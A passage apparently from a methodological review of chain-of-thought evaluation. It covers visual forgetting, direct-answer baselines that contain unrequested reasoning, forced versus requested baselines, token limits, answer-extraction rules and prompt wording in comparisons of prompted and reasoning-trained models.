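| Gemini-4-Argon | 96.7% | 96.9% | 92.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 91.3% | 93.2% | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4% | 78.8% | 1.3 |
| HY4 | 69.2% | 70.9% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0% | 59.4% | 2.7 |

Written steps did not significantly reduce any model's ability to tell which shape was in front. The models' written statements were about as accurate as their direct answers, and their final answers always matched the statements. But at default settings, these models often use hidden reasoning before giving a direct answer, so the first two columns do not compare reasoning with no reasoning. Zhang could turn hidden reasoning off completely in Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With it off, their direct answers were not significantly better or worse than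 their answers with written steps.

Gemini, GPT and Claude referred back to the image and changed their answers to match it. This can't be the main reason that written steps didn't lower accuracy, because Qwen3.8-Max, HY4 and DeepSeek kept to the text they had written and their accuracy didn't fall either. Describing the image accurately seems to have been enough to prevent a drop.

Models may need to reason while answering in order to look at the image again. Zhang turned off reasoning in Qwen3.8-Max, HY4 and DeepSeek for this test. Claude reasoned before every answer about a swapped picture, and GPT did so before 145 of 150, while the amount of reasoning is not reported for Gemini. On an easier set, GPT followed the image in all 59 pairs for which it used no hidden reasoning, but it may have skipped reasoning because those pairs were especially easy. Looking again also did not correct Claude's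 own mistakes. On the 17 questions where its original statement was false, its image effect was −52.9 points, which suggests that it often misread both pictures.

Kancheti and colleagues suggest that short, non-repetitive reasoning may protect proprietary models from losing accuracy. Zhang's results show that short reasoning is not enough to prevent the loss, because models with public weights lost accuracy after writing as few as 51 tokens on average.

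### Changing the prompt or the weights

A more specific instruction also lowered average accuracy. Zhang asked the seven models to look first at where the shapes overlapped and say which outline was complete. On the scenes with balanced cues, they averaged 4.5 points lower than when they answered directly. A similar prompt for photographs lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Molmo-7B-D lost 27.2 points on the drawn scenes because it tended to write that the shape named in the question had the complete outline and then answer yes. Zhang also tested two other methods, having models fill in a structured description of the scene and having them rewrite sentences that overturned their direct answer. Neither beat direct answering on average.

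Training was more successful in a pilot on Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang gave the model its own reasoning about drawn scenes, with the conclusions removed, and trained it to choose the answer that matched the picture. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and rewarded only the final letter. One version saw each piece of reasoning with the picture it described. About 13% of the reasoning was wrong, so this version still learned to disagree with its text sometimes. Another version also saw the reasoning with the twin picture, so text and image disagreed half the time.

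| Test | Before training | Original pictures only | With twin pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image effect, mirrored photographs | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| Image effect, pasted objects | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Gain from written steps, 2,850 questions | −3.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The training transferred from drawn shapes to photographs and removed the loss from written steps, but the steps still gave no useful gain. The training may also have taught the model to rely too little on its written reasoning. With the original reasoning kept, the untrained model retained 98.9% of a set of previously correct answers, compared with 96.2% for the version trained on original pictures and 92.8% for the version trained with twins. These results come from one model, and its training included drawn versions of the left-right questions, so the mirrored photographs tested new images but not a new kind of question.

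### Attention to the image over long chains

Other researchers attribute the lower accuracy to visual forgetting, in which a model uses the image less as it writes more steps. They often measure this through attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. These weights add up to one, so a longer text tends to leave a smaller share for the image. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) argues that early visual evidence therefore becomes harder to reuse.

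*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that attention to the image fell to negligible levels as reasoning continued. Showing the image again at regular intervals, or inserting reminders such as "I have to look back", immediately raised attention and improved accuracy. The researchers concluded that forgetting the image was the fundamental cause of the lower accuracy. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports a test in which researchers removed the image partway through the reasoning. The model depended on the image less by the midpoint.

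The removal test fits Zhang's account too. If the answer is already based on a sentence in the text, removing the image after that sentence will change little. Falling attention to the image is also weak evidence on its own. In Zhang's measurements, attention to the image when the model answered fell by 35% to 46% with written steps, but it also fell by 27% to 33% with irrelevant filler text, which hardly changed accuracy once the format was right.

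Showing the image again helped in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* but not in Zhang's study. Timing may explain the difference. Zhang showed the image again only after the reasoning was complete, when any false sentence was already in the text, whereas showing it at intervals could stop the model from writing one. Chain length may also matter. The longest chains in Zhang's main comparison averaged 307 tokens and came from the reasoning-trained model, which Zhang did not test with a repeated image. Zhang's controls are therefore evidence against forgetting the image as a cause of errors in short chains, but they don't rule it out in long ones.

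*Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes several methods that try to prevent forgetting by bringing visual information back into the chain or rewarding attention to it. *Remember-R1* (2026), for example, rewards a model for mentioning relevant visual details, continuing to attend to the image in later steps, and focusing on the regions that matter to the question. Better accuracy after such training would not show which explanation is right, because a model that learns to name the correct details will also write fewer false sentences.

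## Does a "direct answer" really contain no reasoning?

A "direct answer" often does contain some reasoning. Many models write out their working even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so the baseline already includes part of the effect being measured. This makes reasoning look less helpful than it is, just as a drug looks weaker in a trial if some of the control group take it. The size of the error also differs between models, because some reason unasked on nearly every question and others almost never do.

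Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons that used a direct answer as the baseline. In 16 of them, the model was free to reason in writing. The researchers who ran these comparisons had asked for the final answer, shown the model examples with answers alone, or posed the question with no instruction, as in one of the Wharton conditions.

### The same question in three conditions

To measure the effect of the baseline, Ariel and colleagues had each model answer every question in three ways. In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt included "Let's think step by step." In the requested baseline, it asked for only the final answer, without any working. In the forced baseline, the researchers made the same request but also started the model's reply with the opening of an answer box and allowed at most 16 more tokens. The table shows how Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct responded to a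 question about dividing by a fraction. The correct answer is 3/2.

| Condition | Length of reply | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Requested baseline | 84 tokens, including working | 3/2 |
| Forced baseline | 12 tokens | 10 × 3/2 |
| Chain of thought | 218 tokens | 3/2 |

The main panel had 29 instruction-tuned models with public weights and up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The researchers repeated the experiment on six more models, four of them with at least 70 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship. They turned off the built-in reasoning mode in every model that had one.

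The questions came from GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, and 25 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language problems. The researchers set aside a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished the other analyses, to test whether their findings would hold on new material. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers ran each condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that differed in wording and layout, so that the result would not depend on any single phrasing.

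### How often models reason anyway

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. A model's long-answer share, w, is the proportion of its requested answers that are long. It averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. Model size was a poor predictor of w, which was 27% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 41% for the 70-billion-parameter version, but close to zero for the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3.

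A long answer may only restate the question, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 2,525 requested answers and look for at least one step that the question did not state. It found such a step in no more than 1% of short answers on any benchmark, and in 63% of long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Multiplying the long-answer shares by w, the fraction of answers that were long, suggests that the models reasoned in roughly 27%, 29% and 14% of all requested answers. So w is an upper bound on how often the models reasoned, and sometimes a loose one.

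Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same behaviour in six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that it depends heavily on the type of question. They turned each model's built-in reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, then had GPT-5.5 judge whether the visible reply contained a reasoning step. In a second condition, they also told the model to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

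| Type of question | Replies with reasoning, no further instruction | Replies with reasoning, told to answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.69% | 62.00% |

In models whose reasoning mode could be fully turned off, asking for a direct answer lowered accuracy on open-ended mathematics by about 15 points, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed at around 85%.

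How often a model writes out reasoning can depend on the form of the question as well as its subject. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice mathematics questions as open-ended questions and as questions that proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B wrote reasoning for 87% of the multiple-choice versions and 90% of the open-ended ones, but for only 37% of those that proposed an answer.

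Requested baselines are therefore least reliable in mathematics, where the step-by-step instruction helps most. They understate how much more the instruction helps in mathematics than in other tasks, so they cannot have created that difference. Ariel and colleagues found that chain of thought raised accuracy on the symbolic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard by 14.5 points more than on the language tasks when measured against the requested baseline, and by 18.2 points more against the forced baseline.

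### Estimating what the baseline hides

Let F be a model's accuracy in the forced baseline, R its accuracy in the requested baseline and C its accuracy with chain of thought. Suppose that its short requested answers are as accurate as forced answers, and its long ones as accurate as chain-of-thought answers. Its requested accuracy is then a mixture of the two:

R = (1 − w) × F + w × C

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

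C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F)

Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. The gain is the same over both baselines if a model never gives long answers, but if it always does, the gain over the requested baseline is zero, no matter how much the written steps help.

The assumption holds only roughly. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, 38.0% of the requested answers were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers. The accuracy of the long answers was thus about 70% of the way from that of forced answers to that of chain-of-thought answers. The formula also treats the questions that a model answers at length as typical, although models were somewhat more likely to write long answers to harder questions. This seems to matter little, since a version of the correction based only on questions with short answers led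 to similar choices of models.

A requested baseline can contain a lot of reasoning. On MATH-500, Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions under this baseline, and chain of thought raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced baseline. The formula therefore predicts a gain over the requested baseline of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9).

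The next table covers a smaller sample of 100 questions from each benchmark, so its MATH-500 figures differ slightly.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy, F | 90.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| Requested accuracy, R | 94.9% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Chain-of-thought accuracy, C | 96.3% | 98.9% | 92.0% | 66.0% |
| Long-answer share, w | 76% | 76% | 39% | 1% |
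| Gain over forced baseline | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Gain over requested baseline | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Corrected gain | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

For HotpotQA, w in this table counts answers longer than 64 tokens, because many correct answers are long names. In the other three columns, Qwen4-Max recovers much of the benefit of written reasoning without being told to reason. Claude Opus 5 read 80 of Qwen4-Max's long answers and found a reasoning step in all of them. But Qwen4-Max solved 84% of the MATH-500 sample in the forced baseline, so it needs written steps on only a minority of these problems.

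### Rewording the request

A comparison between models cannot prove that unrequested reasoning raises the baseline, because models that reason more may differ in other ways. Ariel and colleagues therefore used the same model and questions and changed only the sentence in the prompt that asked for the final answer. They tested four versions of that sentence on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

For 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500, w varied by at least 20 percentage points between versions. Requested accuracy rose with w in all of them, but forced accuracy stayed flat. This is strong evidence that the longer answers themselves made the requested baseline more accurate.

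The researchers then tried two more extreme requests. When the prompt gave no instruction about working, every answer on GSM8K was long. When it forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Average forced accuracy varied only from 22.8% to 25.1% across all six requests.

Two teams could therefore test the same models on the same questions and disagree because they worded one sentence differently. On GSM8K, rewording the request changed which model gained more in 13% of model pairs with the requested baseline and in 1% with the forced baseline.

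### Which models seem to benefit

Suppose two models both score 80% with chain of thought. Model A scores 30% in the forced baseline and gives long answers to 80% of questions when asked for the answer alone. Model B scores 40% and never gives long answers. A gains 50 points over the forced baseline and B gains 40. The formula gives A a gain of only 10 points over the requested baseline, while B's gain remains 40.

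Among the 29 models, switching baselines changed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five (18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500). Even among the 314 pairs on MATH-500 whose gains differed by more than five points under both baselines, 50 changed order. Switching prompt templates reversed only about 4% to 8% of pairs. Switching baselines had a similar effect on the six additional models, reversing 9 of 45 comparisons across the three benchmarks.

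Using the corrected gain removed many of the reversals. On MATH-500, the forced-baseline and requested-baseline gains put 84 of the 406 model pairs in different orders before the correction and 24 after it. On GSM8K, the number fell from 83 to 48.

The baseline also affects whether stronger models seem to gain more from chain of thought. With the forced baseline, models that were one point more accurate on MATH-500 before adding chain of thought gained about 1.07 points more from it on average. With the requested baseline, they gained only 0.03 points more. Part of this difference is built into the calculation, because unrequested reasoning raises a model's baseline accuracy and so lowers its measured gain.

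Ariel and colleagues avoided that problem by also comparing gains with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many other benchmarks. Gains still rose less steeply with capability under the requested baseline than under the forced one, but the difference was statistically clear only on BIG-Bench Hard. Comparisons between different sizes of the same model were less consistent. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven of eight series with the requested baseline but in only four with the forced baseline. We would expect the opposite if the requested baseline always obscured the advantage of stronger models.

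### Five examples that seem to do harm

Whether a method appears to help or hurt can even depend on the baseline. Five-shot prompting shows the model five solved questions before the real one, in this experiment with only their final answers. On GSM8K, adding these examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points when the model was asked for the answer alone, but raised it by 2.87 points when the researchers forced the answer.

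The examples taught the models to reply briefly, which reduced w from 43.7% to 4.0% and removed most of the unrequested reasoning that had been raising their accuracy. In the forced baseline, where the models already gave no such reasoning, the examples helped slightly.

This result also weakens the claim about the 16 unconstrained comparisons. Some of those studies, including the original by Wei and colleagues, used answer-only examples as their baseline. If such examples nearly stop modern models from reasoning, they may have done the same in the earlier studies, leaving those baselines with less reasoning than a plain request would have produced.

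Unrequested reasoning should shrink both the gains and the losses measured for the step-by-step instruction itself, without turning one into the other, because 1 − w is never negative. The base prompt that Kancheti and colleagues used for image questions left models free to reason. Under the formula's assumption, this cannot explain why the instruction lowered accuracy, though it may mean the true losses were larger.

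### When forcing changes more than the reasoning

The forced baseline also has a problem, because writing the start of a reply can do more than prevent a long answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely gave long answers on MATH-500, so its two baselines should have been nearly equal. It scored 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began the reply for it. The study does not explain this gap. Leaving this model out reduced the share of reversed pairs on MATH-500 only from 21% to 18%.

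Lei and colleagues forced four models to answer directly by starting each reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box. Average accuracy on open-ended mathematics fell to 32.8%, from 83.8% when the models could write freely with their reasoning mode off. Much of that drop presumably comes from the missing reasoning. But on yes-or-no questions, forced answers were also 9.3 points less accurate than answers the models gave when simply told not to reason. The models wrote almost no reasoning under that instruction, so losing it cannot explain the difference.

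Some models left the box empty or unclosed, put working inside it, or gave one answer and then revised it. Lei and colleagues scored only the first box, even if the model later corrected itself. They also did not tell the models to avoid working in this condition, whereas Ariel and colleagues combined the forced opening with a request for the answer alone. That may be why forcing usually lowered accuracy less in Ariel and colleagues' study. In that study's median model, short requested answers and forced answers to the same MATH-500 questions were almost equally accurate.

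Requested baselines can have formatting problems too. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually wrote just the number, without the box. Under a rule that accepted only boxed answers, it scored 11.4% in the requested baseline and seemed to gain 85.4 points from chain of thought. A more flexible rule raised the requested score to 40.2% and reduced the gain to 56.8 points. Forcing the opening of the box mostly avoids this error.

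### HotpotQA and the limits of answer length

The correction failed on HotpotQA, the benchmark the researchers had kept for testing their findings. Only 20% of the answers longer than 16 tokens contained reasoning. Raising the limit to 64 tokens did not solve the problem, because most answers with reasoning were shorter than that. Multiplying the gains by 1 − w did not bring the ranking of models closer to the ranking from the requested baseline.

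Switching baselines on HotpotQA still reversed 21% of pairs, but this is less striking than on the other benchmarks. Chain of thought changed accuracy very little, by an average of +0.9 points over the requested baseline and −1.3 over the forced one. Even small differences could therefore reorder the models, and changing the prompt template alone reversed about 13% of pairs. Counting tokens is not a general way to detect reasoning, but it works well where a correct answer is a number or a letter and the instruction makes a large difference.

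### Choosing a baseline

Neither baseline is right for every purpose. The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Suitable comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What will the instruction add to an existing application? | The application's current prompt | The result applies only to that prompt |
| What will it add compared with asking for a short answer? | Requested baseline, with the exact wording that users will see | Small changes in wording can alter w |
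| How much do the written steps themselves contribute? | Forced baseline | The forced opening may disturb the answer |

Ariel and colleagues estimated how many points a team would lose by choosing the wrong baseline. They imagined a team that could use chain of thought for only a third of its models and gave it to those with the largest gains in a small trial. If the team would ask the remaining models for the answer alone, selecting by forced-baseline gains instead of requested-baseline gains lost 13.1 points per chosen model on MATH-500 and 8.8 on GSM8K. The opposite mistake lost between 2.4 and 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks.

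A team that has only forced-baseline gains can correct them by multiplying each by 1 − w. In mathematics, 50 questions were enough to estimate w accurately, and the correction removed most of the loss. If the team doesn't yet know how it will prompt its models, it can use each baseline for half of its trial questions. On GSM8K, this reduced the worst-case loss to 1.83 points, compared with 2.78 for the better of the two single-baseline trials.

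### Flagship models without an off switch

Both baselines are easiest to interpret when the evaluator can turn off a model's built-in reasoning. Developers have removed that option from many of their strongest models.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, lists Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject a request to disable thinking. Developers can disable it in Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the two highest effort settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the ordinary off setting but accepts another that turns off the thinking that comes before the reply, again except at the two highest effort settings.

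OpenAI likewise rejects requests to set reasoning effort to "none" in GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The faster GPT-6.1 Terra still accepts that setting. Google's *Gemini thinking* states that users cannot disable thinking in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash has a "minimal" setting, but this does not guarantee that the model won't think.

Even a setting that does turn thinking off controls only the separate reasoning trace. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write "reasoning-style text" in its ordinary output after a user sets its thinking budget to zero. Lei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote such text in 99.9% of its open-ended answers with thinking disabled.

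Evaluators can no longer always force a direct answer either, because Anthropic rejects requests that supply the start of the reply in Claude 4.6 and later models. An evaluator can ask Claude Fable 5.2 for a short answer, but can't prevent it from reasoning first. Counting the visible tokens would not reveal that reasoning, so a w of zero would no longer mean the model had answered directly.

OpenAI hides its models' reasoning text but reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, so an evaluator can pick out the responses that used none. Those responses are not a fair baseline for the whole test because the models reason less on easier questions. When a model has already done hidden reasoning, the gain from a step-by-step instruction measures what further written steps add to that reasoning.

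## What else differs when a prompted model is compared with a reasoning-trained one?

Changing the prompt of the model not trained to reason can change which model scores higher. Kancheti and colleagues tested eight reasoning-trained models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 13 spatial benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself averaged 62.68% without the step-by-step instruction and 59.68% with it. The table shows the difference between each reasoning-trained model's score and each of these averages, in percentage points.

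| Reasoning-trained model | Average accuracy | Lead over backbone without the instruction | Lead over backbone with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-G1 | 63.26% | +0.58 | +3.58 |
| ThinkLite | 62.61% | −0.07 | +2.93 |
| GThinker | 62.52% | −0.16 | +2.84 |
| TreeVGR | 61.11% | −1.57 | +1.43 |
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99% | −1.69 | +1.31 |
| ViGoRL | 60.68% | −2.00 | +1.00 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86% | −3.82 | −0.82 |
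| R1-Onevision | 46.88% | −15.80 | −12.80 |

One model beats the backbone in the third column and six do in the fourth. For the median model, reasoning training seems to cost 1.6 points or to add 1.4. The two columns always differ by three points, which is what the instruction cost the backbone. If T is the accuracy of the reasoning-trained model, P that of the prompted model and D that of the same untrained model without the instruction, then:

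T − P = (T − D) − (P − D)

The last bracket is the gain in accuracy from the step-by-step instruction. On these image questions the gain is negative, so training appears to help more when the trained model is compared with the prompted backbone than with the backbone answering directly. In mathematics the gain is usually positive, so training looks better when the comparison is with direct answers.

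The same thing happens with Kimi-VL on SpatialViz-Bench, a set of 1,180 visualisation problems from Wang and colleagues. The instruction-tuned version scored 32.37% (382 problems) when it answered directly and 23.90% (282) with the step-by-step instruction. The thinking version scored 28.14% (332), so it solved 50 fewer problems than the instruction-tuned version did when answering directly and 50 more than it did with the instruction.

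Most of the thinking version's 50-problem lead comes from cube counting, where it got 44 of 120 problems right and the prompted version got only 6, far fewer than guessing would give. On the other 1,060 problems, the thinking version leads by only 12. If the prompted version failed to give readable answers on cube counting, most of the apparent benefit of reasoning training comes from a formatting problem.

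Both baselines are reasonable. Comparing the reasoning-trained model with P shows whether training a model to reason works better than telling it to. Comparing it with the better of P and D shows whether training beats the best simple use of the original model, provided the evaluator picks the better prompt on separate questions. In both comparisons, though, the two sides usually differ in several ways besides the prompt.

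### Output limits

Reasoning-trained models write much more than prompted ones, so a limit on output length may affect only the reasoning-trained models. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as sorting a list or adding its numbers. Phi-4, an instruction-tuned model from Microsoft, wrote an average of 379 tokens per answer, while Phi-4-reasoning, which has the same number of parameters, wrote 6,066. The study reports that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut reasoning-model accuracy from 72% to 44%, but the same limit would leave most of Phi-4's answers intact.

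If an unfinished response counts as wrong, accuracy under a limit is a product of two numbers:

accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of the finished responses

Suppose a reasoning-trained model solves 80% of a set of problems when it has unlimited space. Under a tight limit, only half its responses finish, and 90% of those are right, so it scores 45%. A prompted model finishes 95% of its responses and gets 65% of those right, for a score of about 62%. The prompted model now looks much better, although the limit has changed neither model's ability. (The 90% is no fair measure of ability either, because the responses that finish tend to be those for easier problems.)

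Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason more briefly and compared them with much larger ones in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. The table shows some of their results on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems.

| Model | Average tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi, 1 trillion parameters | 2,048 | 0.0% |
| Qwen, 80 billion | 2,048 | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2,039 | 3.3% |
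| GLM, 358 billion | 2,039 | 6.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2,020 | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek, 671 billion | 1,978 | 13.3% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, before the new training | 7,683 | 30.0% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, after one version of it | 2,253 | 33.3% |

Two of the large models averaged exactly 2,048 tokens and solved nothing. Most likely, the evaluators stopped these models at 2,048 tokens and every response reached that limit. The small models had a limit of 8,192. The limits also varied among the large models, since Grok-4.1-Fast averaged 9,361 tokens.

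Zeng and colleagues conclude that their method can beat Gemini-3.1-Pro "under matched reasoning-length budgets", but matching the average length is not the same as matching the limit. A model that averages 2,253 tokens under a limit of 8,192 can use 600 on an easy problem and 8,000 on a hard one, while a model limited to 2,048 has to stop there even on hard problems. The comparison therefore mostly shows that the large models did not finish within their token limit.

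Another study of Gemini 3 Flash supports this reading. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) told the model to answer without any reasoning, and it solved 67% of their AIME problems. The two studies may have used different years of the exam, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap between 67% and 3.3%.

Su and colleagues measured how token limits affect models' accuracy when they reason. They tested four models, each under five system prompts that allowed reasoning in code, in comments, in both, in any form, or not at all. They first recorded how many tokens each model used under each prompt, then repeated the test with limits of 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. When limited to half the tokens it had used under each prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the AIME problems using a chain of thought and 53% with the prompt that forbade reasoning.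 With the 30% limit, the scores were 7% and 47%.

Models differed greatly in how many problems they solved with a shortened chain of thought. With a tenth of the usual length, Grok 4.1 still solved 83%, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek solved none. Results also depended on the form of the reasoning. With half the usual length, Gemini solved 47% of the problems when it reasoned in code and none when it reasoned in comments.

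The data do not establish the study's conclusion that incomplete chains actively mislead models. A response that stops before the answer scores zero whether or not its reasoning was misleading, and Su and colleagues do not report how many responses stopped that way. Asking each model for a final answer after the cut would distinguish the effect of misleading reasoning from that of a missing answer. The percentages quoted here all correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so 53% and 17% are probably 16 problems and 5.

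The limits were also unequal in absolute terms, since half of a short answer is a few tokens and half of a long chain may be thousands. A score of 53% on AIME is also very high for a model that answers without reasoning. Lei and colleagues found that a later DeepSeek model wrote out reasoning in nearly all its open-ended answers with its thinking mode off, so DeepSeek-V3.2 may have done the same here.

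The simplest remedy is to give both models the same limit, set it high enough that nearly every response finishes, and report the share that doesn't finish. Kancheti and colleagues did the first two by allowing every model 32,768 tokens. A higher limit does not guarantee a higher score. On the basic tasks that Srivastava and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o-series models were no more accurate at higher reasoning-effort settings.

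An evaluator who wants to account for token use needs a different comparison, with accuracy measured at several token limits. The model that writes less should be allowed to use its remaining tokens for more attempts. Phi-4 can answer a basic problem about 16 times with the tokens Phi-4-reasoning uses to answer it once, and the evaluator can take Phi-4's most common answer.

### Answer extraction

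A rule for finding the final answer can favour whichever model writes in the expected format. Pushkin and colleagues found a gap of 3.0% against 86.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on the same prompt. This gap matters more when the model is compared with others. All three models below received one worked example from GSM8K.

| Model | Program searches for the dataset's answer format | Model restates its final answer |
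|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 60.8% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.0% | 86.9% |

Mathstral, which its developers tuned for multi-step mathematics, is 58 points ahead of Qwen under one method and 15 points behind under the other. A reader who saw only the first result might credit the whole lead to Mathstral's training.

Giving Qwen 16 examples instead of one mostly taught it how to lay out the answer. The extra examples raised its score under the format search from 3.0% to 81.1%, but when Qwen restated its answer, the score fell slightly, from 86.9% to 84.5%. With just one example, adding a sentence that described the required format raised the score under the format search to 83.3%.

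Asking a model to restate its answer can change its measured accuracy, because the model gets another turn to correct the answer or introduce an error. The evaluator should therefore do this for both models or for neither.

Worked examples can also understate what a model not trained to reason can do. Mathstral scored 83.8% on the bare problem but at most 74.2% with human-written examples. With solutions it had written itself, it scored up to 85.5%, which supports the researchers' view that the unfamiliar style caused the difficulty. Llama, by contrast, scored 67.3% on the bare problem and up to 80.3% with human-written examples. In the paper's text, Qwen's best score with human-written examples is 83.4%, but the results table includes one of 87.6%, only a point below Qwen's 88.6% on the bare problem.

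Pushkin and colleagues note that developers commonly use human-written examples to get the scores they publish with new models. Mathstral's official score on GSM8K was 77.1%. Comparing that figure with a reasoning-trained model's score on the problems alone will overstate the value of reasoning training by several points. The same comparison could understate it for other models, such as Llama.

The gap between the two models also depends on whether the test offers answer options. On the cube-counting problems in SpatialViz-Bench, GPT-4o with a reasoning prompt and the reasoning-trained o1 both scored 40.8% when they could choose from four options. When Wang and colleagues removed the options and asked for a number, GPT-4o fell to 8.3% and o1 to 17.7%, more than twice GPT-4o's score.

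Whether a step-by-step prompt raises or lowers measured accuracy can depend on the scoring method. *OmniSpatial* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the 13 spatial benchmarks and tested several ways of collecting answers to its questions. The table shows the gain from a step-by-step prompt in percentage points.

| How the evaluators collected the answer | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GPT-4.1-mini |
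|---|---|---|
| From a fixed place at the end of the response | −0.81 | +0.95 |
| From a field in a JSON object | +1.12 | +0.47 |
| Judge model reads the whole response | −6.21 | +0.34 |

The instruction seems either to make little difference to Qwen's accuracy or to lower it considerably. These figures do not isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the first two methods also required the model to write its answer in a particular format. A fourth condition, in which the model answered directly, produced Qwen's highest score (44.04%) and GPT-4.1-mini's lowest (39.22%). Compared with direct answering, the step-by-step prompt with a fixed answer slot lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points and raised GPT-4.1-mini's by 10.6.

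In their main ranking, Zhang and colleagues read ordinary models' answers from the fixed slot but used a judge model for reasoning-trained ones, whose long responses did not fit the template. The scoring rule therefore differs between the two groups a reader would want to compare. Under the detailed reasoning prompt they chose for the ranking, switching from the slot to the judge changed GPT-4.1-mini's score by only 0.1 points but lowered Qwen's by 3.8. Using the same judge for every model would make the scoring consistent.

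Even when one judge scores every model, some responses may contain no answer it can record. Kancheti and colleagues used one judge for all their models, and it agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o on Vision-G1's responses. But R1-Onevision scored 28.1% in their test with blank images, where random guessing would give 38.83%. A model that answers every question but sees nothing should score close to the guessing rate. R1-Onevision probably gave no recordable answer to many questions, and the same may have happened with real images. Some of its 15.8-point deficit in the opening table could therefore come from failing to choose an option. Reporting each model's share of responses with no readable answer would show how often this happened.

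### Wording and placement

Zhang and colleagues observed that some models are sensitive to the system prompt, and that reasoning-trained models depend less on careful wording. Their figures fit this. Across three prompts, two of which included reasoning instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 51.5% and 52.1% as read by the judge model, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B ranged from 35.9% to 42.1%.

There is little evidence for the second half of the observation, though, because it comes from a single reasoning-trained model, Gemini, whose average accuracy changed less than its accuracy on some tasks. With a simple step-by-step instruction, Gemini's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 42.3% on pattern recognition but fell from 38.6% to 32.5% on questions about imagined viewpoints.

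Other reasoning-trained models do depend on their prompts. The training prompts that Kancheti and colleagues reused differed considerably. ViGoRL's required it to attach image coordinates to its reasoning steps, GThinker's required it to mark the visual clues it used and check them before answering, and VL-Rethinker's required it to question itself regularly. When the researchers instead used the backbone's simple step-by-step prompt, GThinker's average fell from 62.52% to 59.57%, and Vision-G1's fell from 63.26% to 62.06%.

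Those few points change both counts in the opening example. With the simple prompt, Vision-G1 no longer beats the score the backbone gets without the instruction, so none of the eight models does. GThinker drops just below the score the backbone gets with the instruction, leaving five models ahead instead of six.

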